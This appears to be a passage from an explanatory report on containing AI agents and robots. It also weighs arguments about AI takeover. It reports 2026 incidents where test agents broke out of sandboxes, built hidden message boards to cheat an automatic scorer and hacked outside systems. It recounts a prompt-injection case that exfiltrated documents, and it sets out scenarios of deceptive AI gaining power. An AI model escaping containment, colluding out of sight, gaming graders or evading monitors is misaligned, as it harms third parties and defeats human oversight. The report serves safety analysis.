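A container also limits how much of the computer's memory the code can use and gives the code its own set of files, so the code cannot delete files outside the container. But containers on one computer usually share the core of its operating system, and a flaw in that core can let code escape the container.

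A virtual machine imitates an entire computer with its own operating system. Even if code takes over that operating system, it must exploit another flaw to reach the real computer. The extra isolation makes a virtual machine slower to start. It also prevents security software on the real computer from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine, which some of Anthropic's business customers complained about.

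Network limits block all connections except those to approved addresses, but by themselves they don't restrict what the agent does at those addresses. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how a file with hidden instructions could make Claude send a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account, because Anthropic's own address was on the approved list. The company now also checks whose account the connection uses.

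Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let an agent act in other systems. A short-lived credential might work for one task and expire after an hour, so a mistake or theft does less damage. Credentials are safest outside the sandbox, where the agent's code cannot copy them. *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, reports that a coding agent erased the main database of the company PocketOS during a routine task and caused an outage of more than 30 hours. IANS blames excessive access and poorly separated backups as well as the agent. A credential that could read the database but not delete it would have prevented the loss.

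Human approval means that a person accepts or rejects a proposed action. The other layers check whether an action is allowed, while a person can also judge whether it makes sense, but people can be fooled. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude instructions that included sending login details to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repeats. An approval request might not have helped, because it would have gone to the employee who had just pasted in the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have worked reliably.

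The right combination depends on who uses the agent. Anthropic runs code from its chat service in temporary containers on its own servers. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, where the operating system limits which files it can change and blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork, a product for office workers, runs code in a virtual machine because its users often cannot tell whether a technical command is safe. In Anthropic's experience, the widely used isolation software held up well, but the company's custom-built network filter failed.

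### Limits inside the machine

None of these layers measures how fast a robot is moving or whether someone is standing in front of it. Machines also need their own limits that should keep working when the agent's code is wrong.

Firmware is the built-in software that runs a machine's hardware. With signed firmware, the manufacturer signs each approved version with a secret digital key, and the machine runs only versions with a valid signature. An agent can then write programs that use the machine but cannot replace the firmware that enforces the machine's limits. A valid signature shows who approved the firmware and that nobody has changed it since, but the approved version may still be unsafe.

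Speed limits matter because stopping distance rises faster than speed. If a robot travels at speed v, takes time t to react and then slows at a constant rate a, it stops after a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose a robot takes half a second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 2 metres to stop from a speed of 2 metres per second, but only 0.75 metres from 1 metre per second. An area limit keeps the robot away from places where people work. The limit has to allow for the stopping distance, because a robot that starts braking at the edge of a forbidden area will end up inside it.

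A physical stop switch cuts power to the motors through its own wiring, so it works even when the software has frozen. Somebody has to be close enough to press it, like the organiser who switched off the robot dog in Project Fetch. The switch suits a wheeled robot better than a drone, which falls if its motors stop in flight.

An incident in China shows why a machine needs these protections even when no AI agent has escaped. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident database, describes a humanoid robot that moved violently during a test and endangered workers. It attributes the movements to badly tuned software meant to restore the robot's balance. Keeping workers away from the robot and having a stop switch could have helped, whereas sandboxing the programmer's computer would not have.

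In August 2026 Anthropic opened a preview of the Model Hardware Standard, which lets agents operate laboratory instruments and robot arms. The software for each device gives the agent a file listing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. This helps an agent avoid mistakes with an unfamiliar machine, but the limits only provide protection if they are enforced. Anthropic says that Claude still needs expert oversight because its physical reasoning is limited. For example, researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to explain to Claude that foam in the samples, not a software bug, had caused errors in an experiment. Anthropic plans to use the preview to develop safety tests, so it is too early to judge how well the standard protects people.

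### Which layer catches which error

Suppose a warehouse asks a coding agent to reprogram its robots to deliver boxes faster. The agent writes code in a container, tests it in a simulator and can load it onto one real robot.

| Error | Layer that catches it |
|---|---|
| The program fills the computer's memory | The container's cap on memory |
| The agent deletes the folder of floor maps | The container, if it holds only a copy of the maps |
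| The program uploads the maps to a public website | Network limits |
| The agent sends an untested version to all 40 robots | A credential that works for only one robot |
| A new route crosses the aisle where people pack boxes | A supervisor who reviews the route, or the robot's area limit |
| The robot drives too fast with a heavy load | The robot's speed limit |
| The agent tries to remove the speed limit to meet its delivery target | Signed firmware |
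| A dirty sensor fails to detect a person | A worker who presses the stop switch |
| The robot takes every box to the wrong packing station | None of them |

The last error gets through because the robot is allowed to visit every packing station. Only a test of the deliveries, or a person who knows where the boxes belong, would reveal it.

Some of the other protections depend on how people set them up. The area limit protects the packing aisle only if somebody has marked the aisle correctly and the agent cannot edit the robot's map. The protections can also work together. If the sensor is dirty, a low speed limit gives the worker more time to reach the switch.

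### The containment failures of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had reached real computer systems during tests meant to keep them offline. OpenAI's models broke out of their sandboxes, while Anthropic's used an internet connection that people had left open by mistake.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of how well models could break into software. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without internet access, but they could all use the same internal service. They found flaws in that service, used it to exchange messages and got onto the internet. On July 11 they began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

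METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between July 7 and 13, and that 700 joined the attack. They were mostly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat. Difficult tasks seem to have contributed, since 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved.

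Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Agents left their first message in May, and an OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access late that month. In early July the agents' activity made the shared service fail. The staff who rebuilt it did not know how significant the messages were, and the agents had a new message board by July 8. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on July 21.

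OpenAI had not applied the monitoring it used elsewhere to these tests. It says its current system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test. METR and Redwood did not assess the safeguards. They took no payment from OpenAI, which makes their account of the agents' behaviour more credible.

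OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left them connected. In one incident, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems.

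The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, criticises Anthropic because that incident went undetected for about three months. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others that were similar or worse.

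In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to problems with the models' behaviour. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. In a simulated version of one test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic therefore still cannot rely on the newer models to stop when a sandbox fails.

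Having several layers should help. If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their failures are independent, only 0.1% (0.1³) will get past all three. But one cause can defeat more than one layer. Anthropic found that a monitor designed to review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. A network block avoids this failure because it does not rely on the model's reasoning.

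Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had mostly relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks outside testers to check that the sandbox is sealed before every test, confirm that each task is solvable, and monitor the model as it works. Testers should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access, because if that is false, the model may treat real systems as part of the exercise.

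Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks and that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI also tells staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The pauses were costly, which suggests both companies took the failures seriously, but neither shows whether the new safeguards work.

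### Whether any incident involved physical equipment

The two companies' reports of these incidents describe agents reaching servers, accounts and data, but none taking control of a robot, drone or factory machine. There may be undisclosed cases. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones.

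OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Forescout accidentally destroyed hardware while using Claude to help adapt an attack for a different model of industrial controller, a small computer that runs equipment such as pumps and motors. The accident shows that a program can ruin equipment without a robot arm or a weapon. People had chosen the target and gave Claude a great deal of guidance, so the damage was not caused by an escaped agent. The drone that flew into a wall in Andon Labs' authorised test was likewise following code that people had chosen to run.

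An agent that can break into a company's servers might also reach machines connected to them, so the network between office computers and machines needs its own restrictions. Speed limits and stop switches matter most when those restrictions fail, because they still work after an intruder has taken over the computer that sends the commands.

### A willing user can carry the code out

A sandbox does not prevent the user from loading the finished program onto a machine, which is usually the reason for writing it. The group in Yemen did not need Claude to escape a sandbox, since its members fired the rocket themselves. No containment alarm would have gone off, because users normally copy their own files.

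Limits built into a machine are weak protection against an owner who wants to cause harm. A manufacturer can use signed firmware to enforce limits on the robots it sells, which protects people from careless buyers and faulty code. But people who build their own machines decide which limits to include, and open autopilots exist partly so that owners can change the software. Requiring human approval for each step does not help either if the person approving the steps wants the weapon.

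Sandboxing is therefore a defence against accidents and against AI systems that act without permission, and hardly a defence against deliberate misuse.

### Why people stop checking

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the program asked permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. But Anthropic found that users paid less attention to each request as the number grew, and the problem appeared within weeks.

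Better models can make people less careful when reviewing an agent's requests. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day. If one request in 20 is wrong, a careful reviewer finds five errors a day and has good reason to keep reading. If a better model gets only one request in 2,000 wrong, the reviewer finds one error every 20 days. Approving requests without reading them then saves time and is almost always correct, so the reviewer is likely to be inattentive when a bad request arrives.

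Companies have responded by having agents ask users for permission less often. Limiting which files and network connections Claude Code could use cut its permission requests by 84%, because it could work freely within those limits. Anthropic also offers a mode in which a classifier handles many approvals in place of the user, though it misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Users can also approve a whole plan before the work starts. A plan is easier to review than dozens of separate commands, but it cannot cover problems that the agent discovers later.

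Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to still supervise, but in a different way. Interrupting works when the agent edits text, because a person can usually undo a bad change. But a person watching a robot may notice a mistake too late to prevent a collision.

The pressure to drop approvals is also economic. In its account of the drone tests, Anthropic writes that people approved nearly every action early coding agents took, but within a few months trusted them with long tasks. It expects people to see human oversight "as a cost rather than a safeguard" once models control robots reliably enough. A warehouse that waits for a supervisor to approve every new route will deliver more slowly than a competitor that does not.

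There is a reasonable case for dropping many human approvals. An approval request that nobody reads provides no protection and can make a company think it has a safeguard when it does not. Inside a sealed sandbox with a simulator, most mistakes do little harm, and having a person approve each action would only slow the work.

The case for keeping some approvals depends on how much damage an error could do as well as how often errors happen. Expected damage is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause. If a better model makes errors a tenth as often, but its owner gives it access to machines that can do 100 times as much harm, the expected damage is ten times higher. Anthropic writes that its models have become less likely to fail, but that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access it would have refused a year earlier.

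People may also know things that the agent cannot find out, such as that a school group will visit the warehouse in the afternoon. A supervisor can use such knowledge only if the agent has to wait for an answer at the right moment.

The best time to require human approval is just before a step that is hard to undo. In a warehouse, for example, an agent writing robot code could revise it hundreds of times in a simulator without asking anyone, but would need approval to load a new version on a real robot, change a speed or area limit, or spend money. The supervisor would then make one substantial decision instead of hundreds of small ones, and could try the new version on a single robot before the others received it. If the agent finished 20 versions a day, though, the supervisor would probably stop reading the requests, so it would be better to load one version a week and check it properly.

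## Whether an AI system could build weapons or robots on its own initiative

Sandboxes and approval rules exist partly to limit what an AI system can do if it acts against its operators' intent. The containment failures of 2026 affected only computers, and no publicly known system has tried to build a weapon or robot without being asked. The concern that one might is therefore based on an argument about more capable models, and informed people disagree about almost every step of that argument.

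### The argument

Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and the model may acquire a goal that produces good scores but differs from what the developer intended. In AI 2027, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a company trains a system called Agent-4 mainly to succeed at difficult tasks and can check its honesty only in narrow areas. Agent-4 ends up pursuing success at its tasks and treating most of the company's rules as obstacles.

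For an AI system, almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and influence, and harder to reach after somebody switches the system off. Very different goals could therefore lead to the same behaviour, an idea known as instrumental convergence. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* retells the best-known illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a very powerful AI has the seemingly safe goal of making exactly one million paper clips. The AI can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it can always use more resources to check the count.

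People run everything an AI depends on, including power stations, chip factories and repair crews, so they can stop it if they oppose its goal. Robots that mine, build and repair without people would remove that obstacle. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to give a far more capable AI the goals its makers intend, and that such an AI would end up killing everyone, even if it did not hate people. Kokotajlo expects human extinction by default because a superintelligent AI could pursue its goals better without people, according to a summary of his interview with Rodriguez.

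Even if power would be useful to an AI system, the system won't necessarily try to seize it. Most people would find a million dollars useful but don't rob a bank, because they have other values and might get caught. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, presents dangerous power-seeking as likely only if the system cares enough about its goal, lacks values that would hold it back, and has a good chance of success.

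### A robot economy that governments ask for

AI 2027 describes a scenario in which a robot build-up begins in 2028, when an AI system called Agent-5 is advising the US government. Agent-5 convinces the armed forces that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and Chinese AI systems tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments create special economic zones where they waive most rules, and investors put in trillions of dollars. Human workers build the first factories by following instructions that the AI sends to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Robots from those factories then help build better factories, and most of the new capacity is used to expand production further.

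By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. The American and Chinese systems later agree on a joint successor that serves their own aims. In 2030, the successor releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone, and drones kill most of the survivors.

In the scenario AI 2027, governments ask for robot factories, so the AI, Agent-5, has to hide only its goal. This makes the scenario more plausible, since hiding an industry would be extremely difficult. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in late 2027, but it waits because people might still manage to switch it off.

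The scenario is openly a guess about the strategy of systems more capable than any person, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It tells a detailed story instead of making the abstract claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win. The detail makes the story easier to criticise but doesn't make it more likely.

### What would have to hold

To build weapons or robots on its own initiative, an AI system would need an unintended goal, freedom to act on it before people noticed, computing power, money, human help, factories and enough time. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

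Models sometimes pursue an unintended goal. AI 2027 cites an OpenAI training run in which models cheated the grading system and were caught partly because they wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning. However, the goals in such cases have been narrow. Cheating to get a better score is not evidence of a goal beyond the score, and there is no public evidence that a deployed model has followed a plan of its own for months.

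The evidence on detection is mixed. OpenAI took weeks to understand its agents' unauthorised messages, but investigators could later read much of the agents' reasoning. AI 2027 assumes that investigators will lose this advantage because future systems will think in a form that neither people nor weaker AIs can follow. If developers keep models' reasoning readable and honest, it will be much harder for a system to hide a plan.

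A system that escaped its developer would need computers to run on. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models are getting better at simplified versions of the tasks they would need to copy themselves to other machines. But a large model needs specialised chips, whose owners may notice unauthorised use. The hardware needed for a given ability falls over time, partly because algorithms improve. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, attributes about half of the progress in scaling AI since 2020 to better algorithms. In the scenario, the AI system Agent-4 doesn't need to find other computers because it never escapes. Its developer already supplies them and trusts it with more responsibility as long as it appears obedient.

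For an AI system trying to build robots, money looks like a smaller obstacle to starting than to expanding. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, so a thousand of them would cost $13.5 million before electricity, premises and repairs. A large online theft could cover that, but not the cost of building an industry. Earning the money through honest business would take longer. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, compares watching Claude run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand. He expects AI to transform manufacturing, so he has no obvious reason to understate its abilities.

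The system could hire people, as the reporter Matt Smith did when his drone project stalled. Kokotajlo suggests that superintelligent AI could coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. The workers might never learn what they were building or for whom. But any worker or supplier could ask questions, and large projects also involve banks, inspectors and neighbours.

Factories would be the hardest thing to hide. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's largest plants. Building those plants would take around 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. Building a new plant takes at least six to nine months in China and usually more than two years in the West, although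 a Western car plant can switch to a new product in six to ten months.

A long project also gives people more time to discover it. If they have a 5% chance of discovering it each month, the project has about a 16% chance of remaining undiscovered for three years (0.95^36). If the monthly chance is 1%, it has about a 70% chance. A system that waits might also be retired before it could act, since developers often replace their models. Agent-4 deals with this by designing its successor to serve Agent-4's aims.

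The seven conditions are connected, as the steps in Drone-Bench were. A system clever enough to hide its goal would probably also be good at making money and managing people. If each condition had an independent 50% chance, all seven would hold less than 1% of the time (0.5^7). Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that AI becomes extremely capable, and that each condition has a 90% chance of holding if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but all seven now hold about 24% of the time. A long list of conditions is therefore reassuring only if they could fail for separate reasons. The probabilities here are invented, so neither result is a forecast.

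### How robots could multiply

If robots can build robots, a few can become many without a matching supply of human workers. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought divide this growth into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the robots and their factories produce a complete copy of themselves about once a year. In the third, very small machines build things at close to the scale of molecules.

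The one-year figure assumes that AI can do all mental work but that machines are no better than today's. If a population of robots starts at N₀ and doubles every d years, then after t years it numbers

N = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

Suppose 1,000 robots have all the mines, power stations and factories they need to copy themselves, and everything doubles once a year. There are 2,000 robots after one year, 4,000 after two, about a million after ten and about a billion after 20. If doubling takes two years, reaching a million takes 20 years.

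The starting number of robots therefore matters a lot. A hidden group of 1,000 robots would need ten years of perfect copying to reach a million, while human factories could build that many much sooner. An AI system would get a large number of robots faster by having people build the first million, as in AI 2027.

Binder estimated how fast an automated economy could grow, using the US input-output tables for 2017. These record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. He treated robots and computer chips as equipment that replaces workers, and calculated the fastest rate at which the whole economy could expand. He found that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years if he allowed for construction delays.

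The economy grows much more slowly today because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would make little sense without people to staff them. If factories could also produce their workers, reinvesting far more would make sense. Binder estimates that even an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

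| | What doubles | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***The Industrial Explosion*** | Robots and the factories that make them | About 1 year | AI does all mental work, with today's machines |
| **Binder** | The physical output of a fully automated economy | About 1 year, or well under 2 with construction delays | AI matches human workers at a competitive cost |
| **AI 2027** | The robot economy in the special zones | About 1 year alone, and less if it trades with people | Superintelligent AI runs it and governments waive the rules |
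| **Denain and Rivière** | Actual yearly production of humanoid robots, 2022 to 2025 | 6 months | None, but production started from almost nothing |

The agreement among the three estimates of about a year is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all assume the hardest part, an AI that can do essentially any mental work. Binder writes that current systems are not close to this. Some proponents expect growth to speed up later. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, and AI 2027 points out that some insects and plants double their numbers in weeks. Insects show that such speeds are physically possible, but nobody knows how to build a factory that works like an insect.

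There is some historical evidence that output of a single product can double every year. According to Denain and Rivière, US production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. The government achieved this by redirecting factories and materials from other uses. A whole economy has no outside factories or materials to redirect, so the wartime record is weaker evidence for Binder's claim than for a sudden surge in robot production.

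Even with a suitable AI, the change would be slow at first. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which demand for robots becomes enormous at the end of 2027 while people still run the factories. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. One limit is the supply of precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

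AI 2027 describes production of a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, two years earlier. The comparison is rough because the figure covers many kinds of robot. The world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. The number of robots is therefore weak evidence of how independent of people an AI could become, since the robots would also have to be able to do the work.

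Bareis, Ackerl and Heil criticize this kind of forecasting. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including growth models that assume acceleration. Their criticism is fair for the later stages, for which there is almost no data. Binder's calculation uses detailed data, but it comes from factories that people run, so we can't tell from it whether AI could take over all the jobs.

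### Hands, repairs and know-how

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could do without human workers. Cotra, who works at METR, calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could maintain itself and grow after every human had died. It would have to run and repair mines, power plants and chip factories. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

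Part of the disagreement is about whether robots are limited by their hardware or their software. Lee thinks today's robot hands are far worse than human hands, which have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. According to the discussion's moderator, Clara Collier, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that we don't even have the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so developers can't collect the data to train a robot to use touch as people do.

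Cotra thinks the brains are the bigger problem. Binder agrees, and he has a good argument from remote control that a skilled mind can do a lot with a crude hand. People have handled radioactive material through mechanical arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through machines. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. Factories could also replace tools meant for fingers with tools that attach directly to a robot arm.

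This answers much of the objection about hands, but Lee's objection about reliability is harder. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week may work well in a demonstration and still be useless in a mine. Lee has seen practical problems slow much simpler machines. He once wrote that a company's pavement delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later, the company had grown, but its robots still weren't everywhere.

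The effect of breakdowns on growth is easy to calculate. If each robot builds b new robots a year and a fraction w of the old ones wear out, the population changes each year by a factor of

1 + b − w

If each robot builds one new robot a year (b = 1) and none wear out, the population doubles every year. If half the robots wear out each year, it grows by only 50% a year, and a thousandfold increase takes about 17 years instead of ten. If they all wear out within a year, the population never grows.

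This simple model exaggerates the problem if robots are a small part of the cost of an automated economy. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow growth. A robot that lasts a tenth as long costs roughly ten times as much to keep in service, so moderately unreliable robots might be good enough, but robots that break every week would be far too unreliable.

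Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists have unwritten knowledge about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because chips are so profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn the rest by trial and error. Trial and error is slow with physical equipment, though, as the RoboBuilder team found even with small robots built from ready-made parts.

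Lee expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs, with people carrying parts, making repairs and dealing with awkward cases. The need for this human work would hardly prevent an industrial explosion. Binder calculates that if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. But an AI system still couldn't operate without people, because the last 5% might include replacing a part that a power station needs to keep running. The economy could therefore grow extremely fast for years while AI remained dependent on people.

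### The case that people will stay in control

Lee doubts that the machines will be ready, but other sceptics doubt that people would ever let AI systems control them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may increase indefinitely, but deny that a capable system must become powerful, because people decide what it may control.

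Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that companies try out a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paper clips "as quickly as possible" stole them or ran through traffic, its owner would switch it off and redesign it. A system that took every order literally would therefore never be put in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect careless companies to lose business, and they cite self-driving cars as an example. The cautious company Waymo leads the market, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025.

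"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. The paper compares it to an asteroid that had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements removed the doubt. A speculative risk in this sense still needs attention, since astronomers had to take those measurements to find out.

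One objection is that a deceptive system would pass the tests. In AI 2027, Agent-4 behaves well because good behaviour earns it more responsibility, so gradual adoption is how it gains power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can inspect a model's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and add protections outside the model that work whatever its intentions. Similar methods catch Agent-4 in AI 2027, but the company's leaders find the evidence inconclusive and carry on because a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people would act on a warning.

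Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggest when their confidence in market pressure is justified. They contrast cars, where a crash is visible and somebody gets blamed, with social media, where researchers still argue about what harm it causes. A robot that drops dishes is like a car, but a system that gives slightly slanted advice about which factories to build is more like social media, and market pressure would do much less to correct it.

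Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, because it involves secret capabilities and a different kind of competition. That is reasonable for an essay about the civilian economy, but it leaves out the route that AI 2027 describes, in which two governments waive their rules because they fear each other. Binder similarly argues that if one country bans automated factories, another can become much richer and better armed by allowing them. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects more generally that AI could spread gradually and still be unlike earlier technologies. She accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that the change will be slow, but argues that this does not show that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

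Their argument is strong for the next few years, when systems still make visible mistakes and owners have good reason to supervise expensive robots. It weakens as systems become more reliable, because good performance persuades people to stop checking. The containment failures also showed that agents can gain access that nobody decided to give them.

### Cheaper routes than robots

Even an AI system with a dangerous goal and plenty of freedom might have little reason to build its own weapons, because armed forces, drone factories and badly protected computers already exist. Breaking into a network takes hours or days, while building a robot factory takes at least months and attracts attention.

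| Route | What the system would gain | Why it would still need people |
|---|---|---|
| **Hacking** | Money, information and control of machines that are online | People repair the computers and keep the power on |
| **Persuasion or payment** | Workers, permits and factories | People can refuse, leave or talk |
| **Existing weapons** | Force without having to build anything | People supply fuel, ammunition and maintenance |
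| **Its own robots** | Labour that needs nobody's consent | It wouldn't, if the robots could also make chips, electricity and more robots |

The containment failures and the humanoid tests showed that AI models are much better at hacking than at handling objects, so hacking is the most immediate concern.

Evidence on how well AI systems persuade people depends on what the systems are asking people to do. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests. They note that many persuasion tests measure only whether people change an opinion or give up a small sum. But a system trying to get a factory built could offer builders good wages and investors good returns, without asking anyone to act against their own interests. AI 2027 has Agent-5 rely on ordinary lobbying and useful advice, and says the story would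 work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

Existing weapons are also quicker to use than new ones. The system in AI 2027 kills most people with biological weapons and uses drones only against the survivors. Its millions of robots play little part in the attack but matter afterwards, because they keep the power stations and factories running without people.

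The best reply to the argument that an AI system would have easier ways to do harm than building weapons or robots is that it would still need people to maintain its computers. Hacking or stolen missiles might let it do enormous damage, but if it killed those people, it would soon stop working too. Starting a nuclear war would be especially self-defeating, since the bombs would probably destroy chip factories and power grids. Cotra therefore regards self-sufficiency as a requirement for any AI that set out to cause human extinction. If she is right, the slow progress of robotics provides some protection against extinction while it lasts.

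This protection fails if a system does not plan ahead or has a goal that does not require it to survive, because it would then have no reason to hold back. An agent as reckless as those in the 2026 incidents could do a lot of harm without planning a year ahead if it had access to something more dangerous than a web server.

A system could also take control without killing everyone. It might leave most of the economy as it was and rule through people who obeyed because of money, threats or sincere belief. Lee thinks it will become technically possible, a decade or more before robots can replace people, for an AI to run a society whose members wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. He hopes people would refuse. Dictatorships have managed with unwilling workers, so refusal is not guaranteed, but a human dictator starts with police and soldiers.

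People could use the cheaper routes too. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger of superintelligent AI is the power it gives and the dangerous technologies it makes easier to build, whether or not the AI escapes control. Even people who find a rogue AI absurd therefore have reason to worry about someone using an obedient one. Many defences would help in both cases, including secure networks, checks on orders for dangerous materials, and limits on what any one account can control.

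To assess the risk of AI systems going rogue, Cotra suggests tracking how many people the systems still need. She guesses that they need tens of millions today, counting everyone whose work keeps the chips, power and data centres going. If the number fell to a few thousand, a system would need to coerce or recruit only a small group. Lee thinks that even a largely automated society would need far more people than that, because the remaining jobs would be spread across the world, including work in Chilean mines and on cables in crawl spaces. Cotra would like someone to carefully count the jobs that machines cannot yet do, which would help settle the question.

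## How fiction shapes public and policy concern

The idea of machines turning on their builders is about a century older than coding agents. Most people know it from films, and officials and campaigners often cite the same few titles when they argue about autonomous weapons. The stories got some important things right, but they leave out most of the work of building a weapon.

### What five well-known stories depict

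Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot". In the play, a company makes artificial workers, governments buy them as soldiers, and the workers eventually kill almost everyone. In *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones that became a film in 1970, the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles. The computer joins its Soviet counterpart and rules by threatening to fire the missiles.

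In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games breaks into a military computer and starts a simulated nuclear war, which the computer nearly turns into a real one. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and builds machines to hunt the survivors. In the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), a company sells tiny drones that recognise faces and carry explosives, and unknown people, not a rebellious AI, use them to kill politicians and students.

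| | Where the weapons come from | What the story skips | What it anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***R.U.R.*** | A company sells robots to governments | Failed prototypes and field tests | Human customers, and robots that depend on human know-how |
| ***Colossus*** | The computer receives existing missiles | A trial on less dangerous tasks | Existing weapons as a quicker route to power than new ones |
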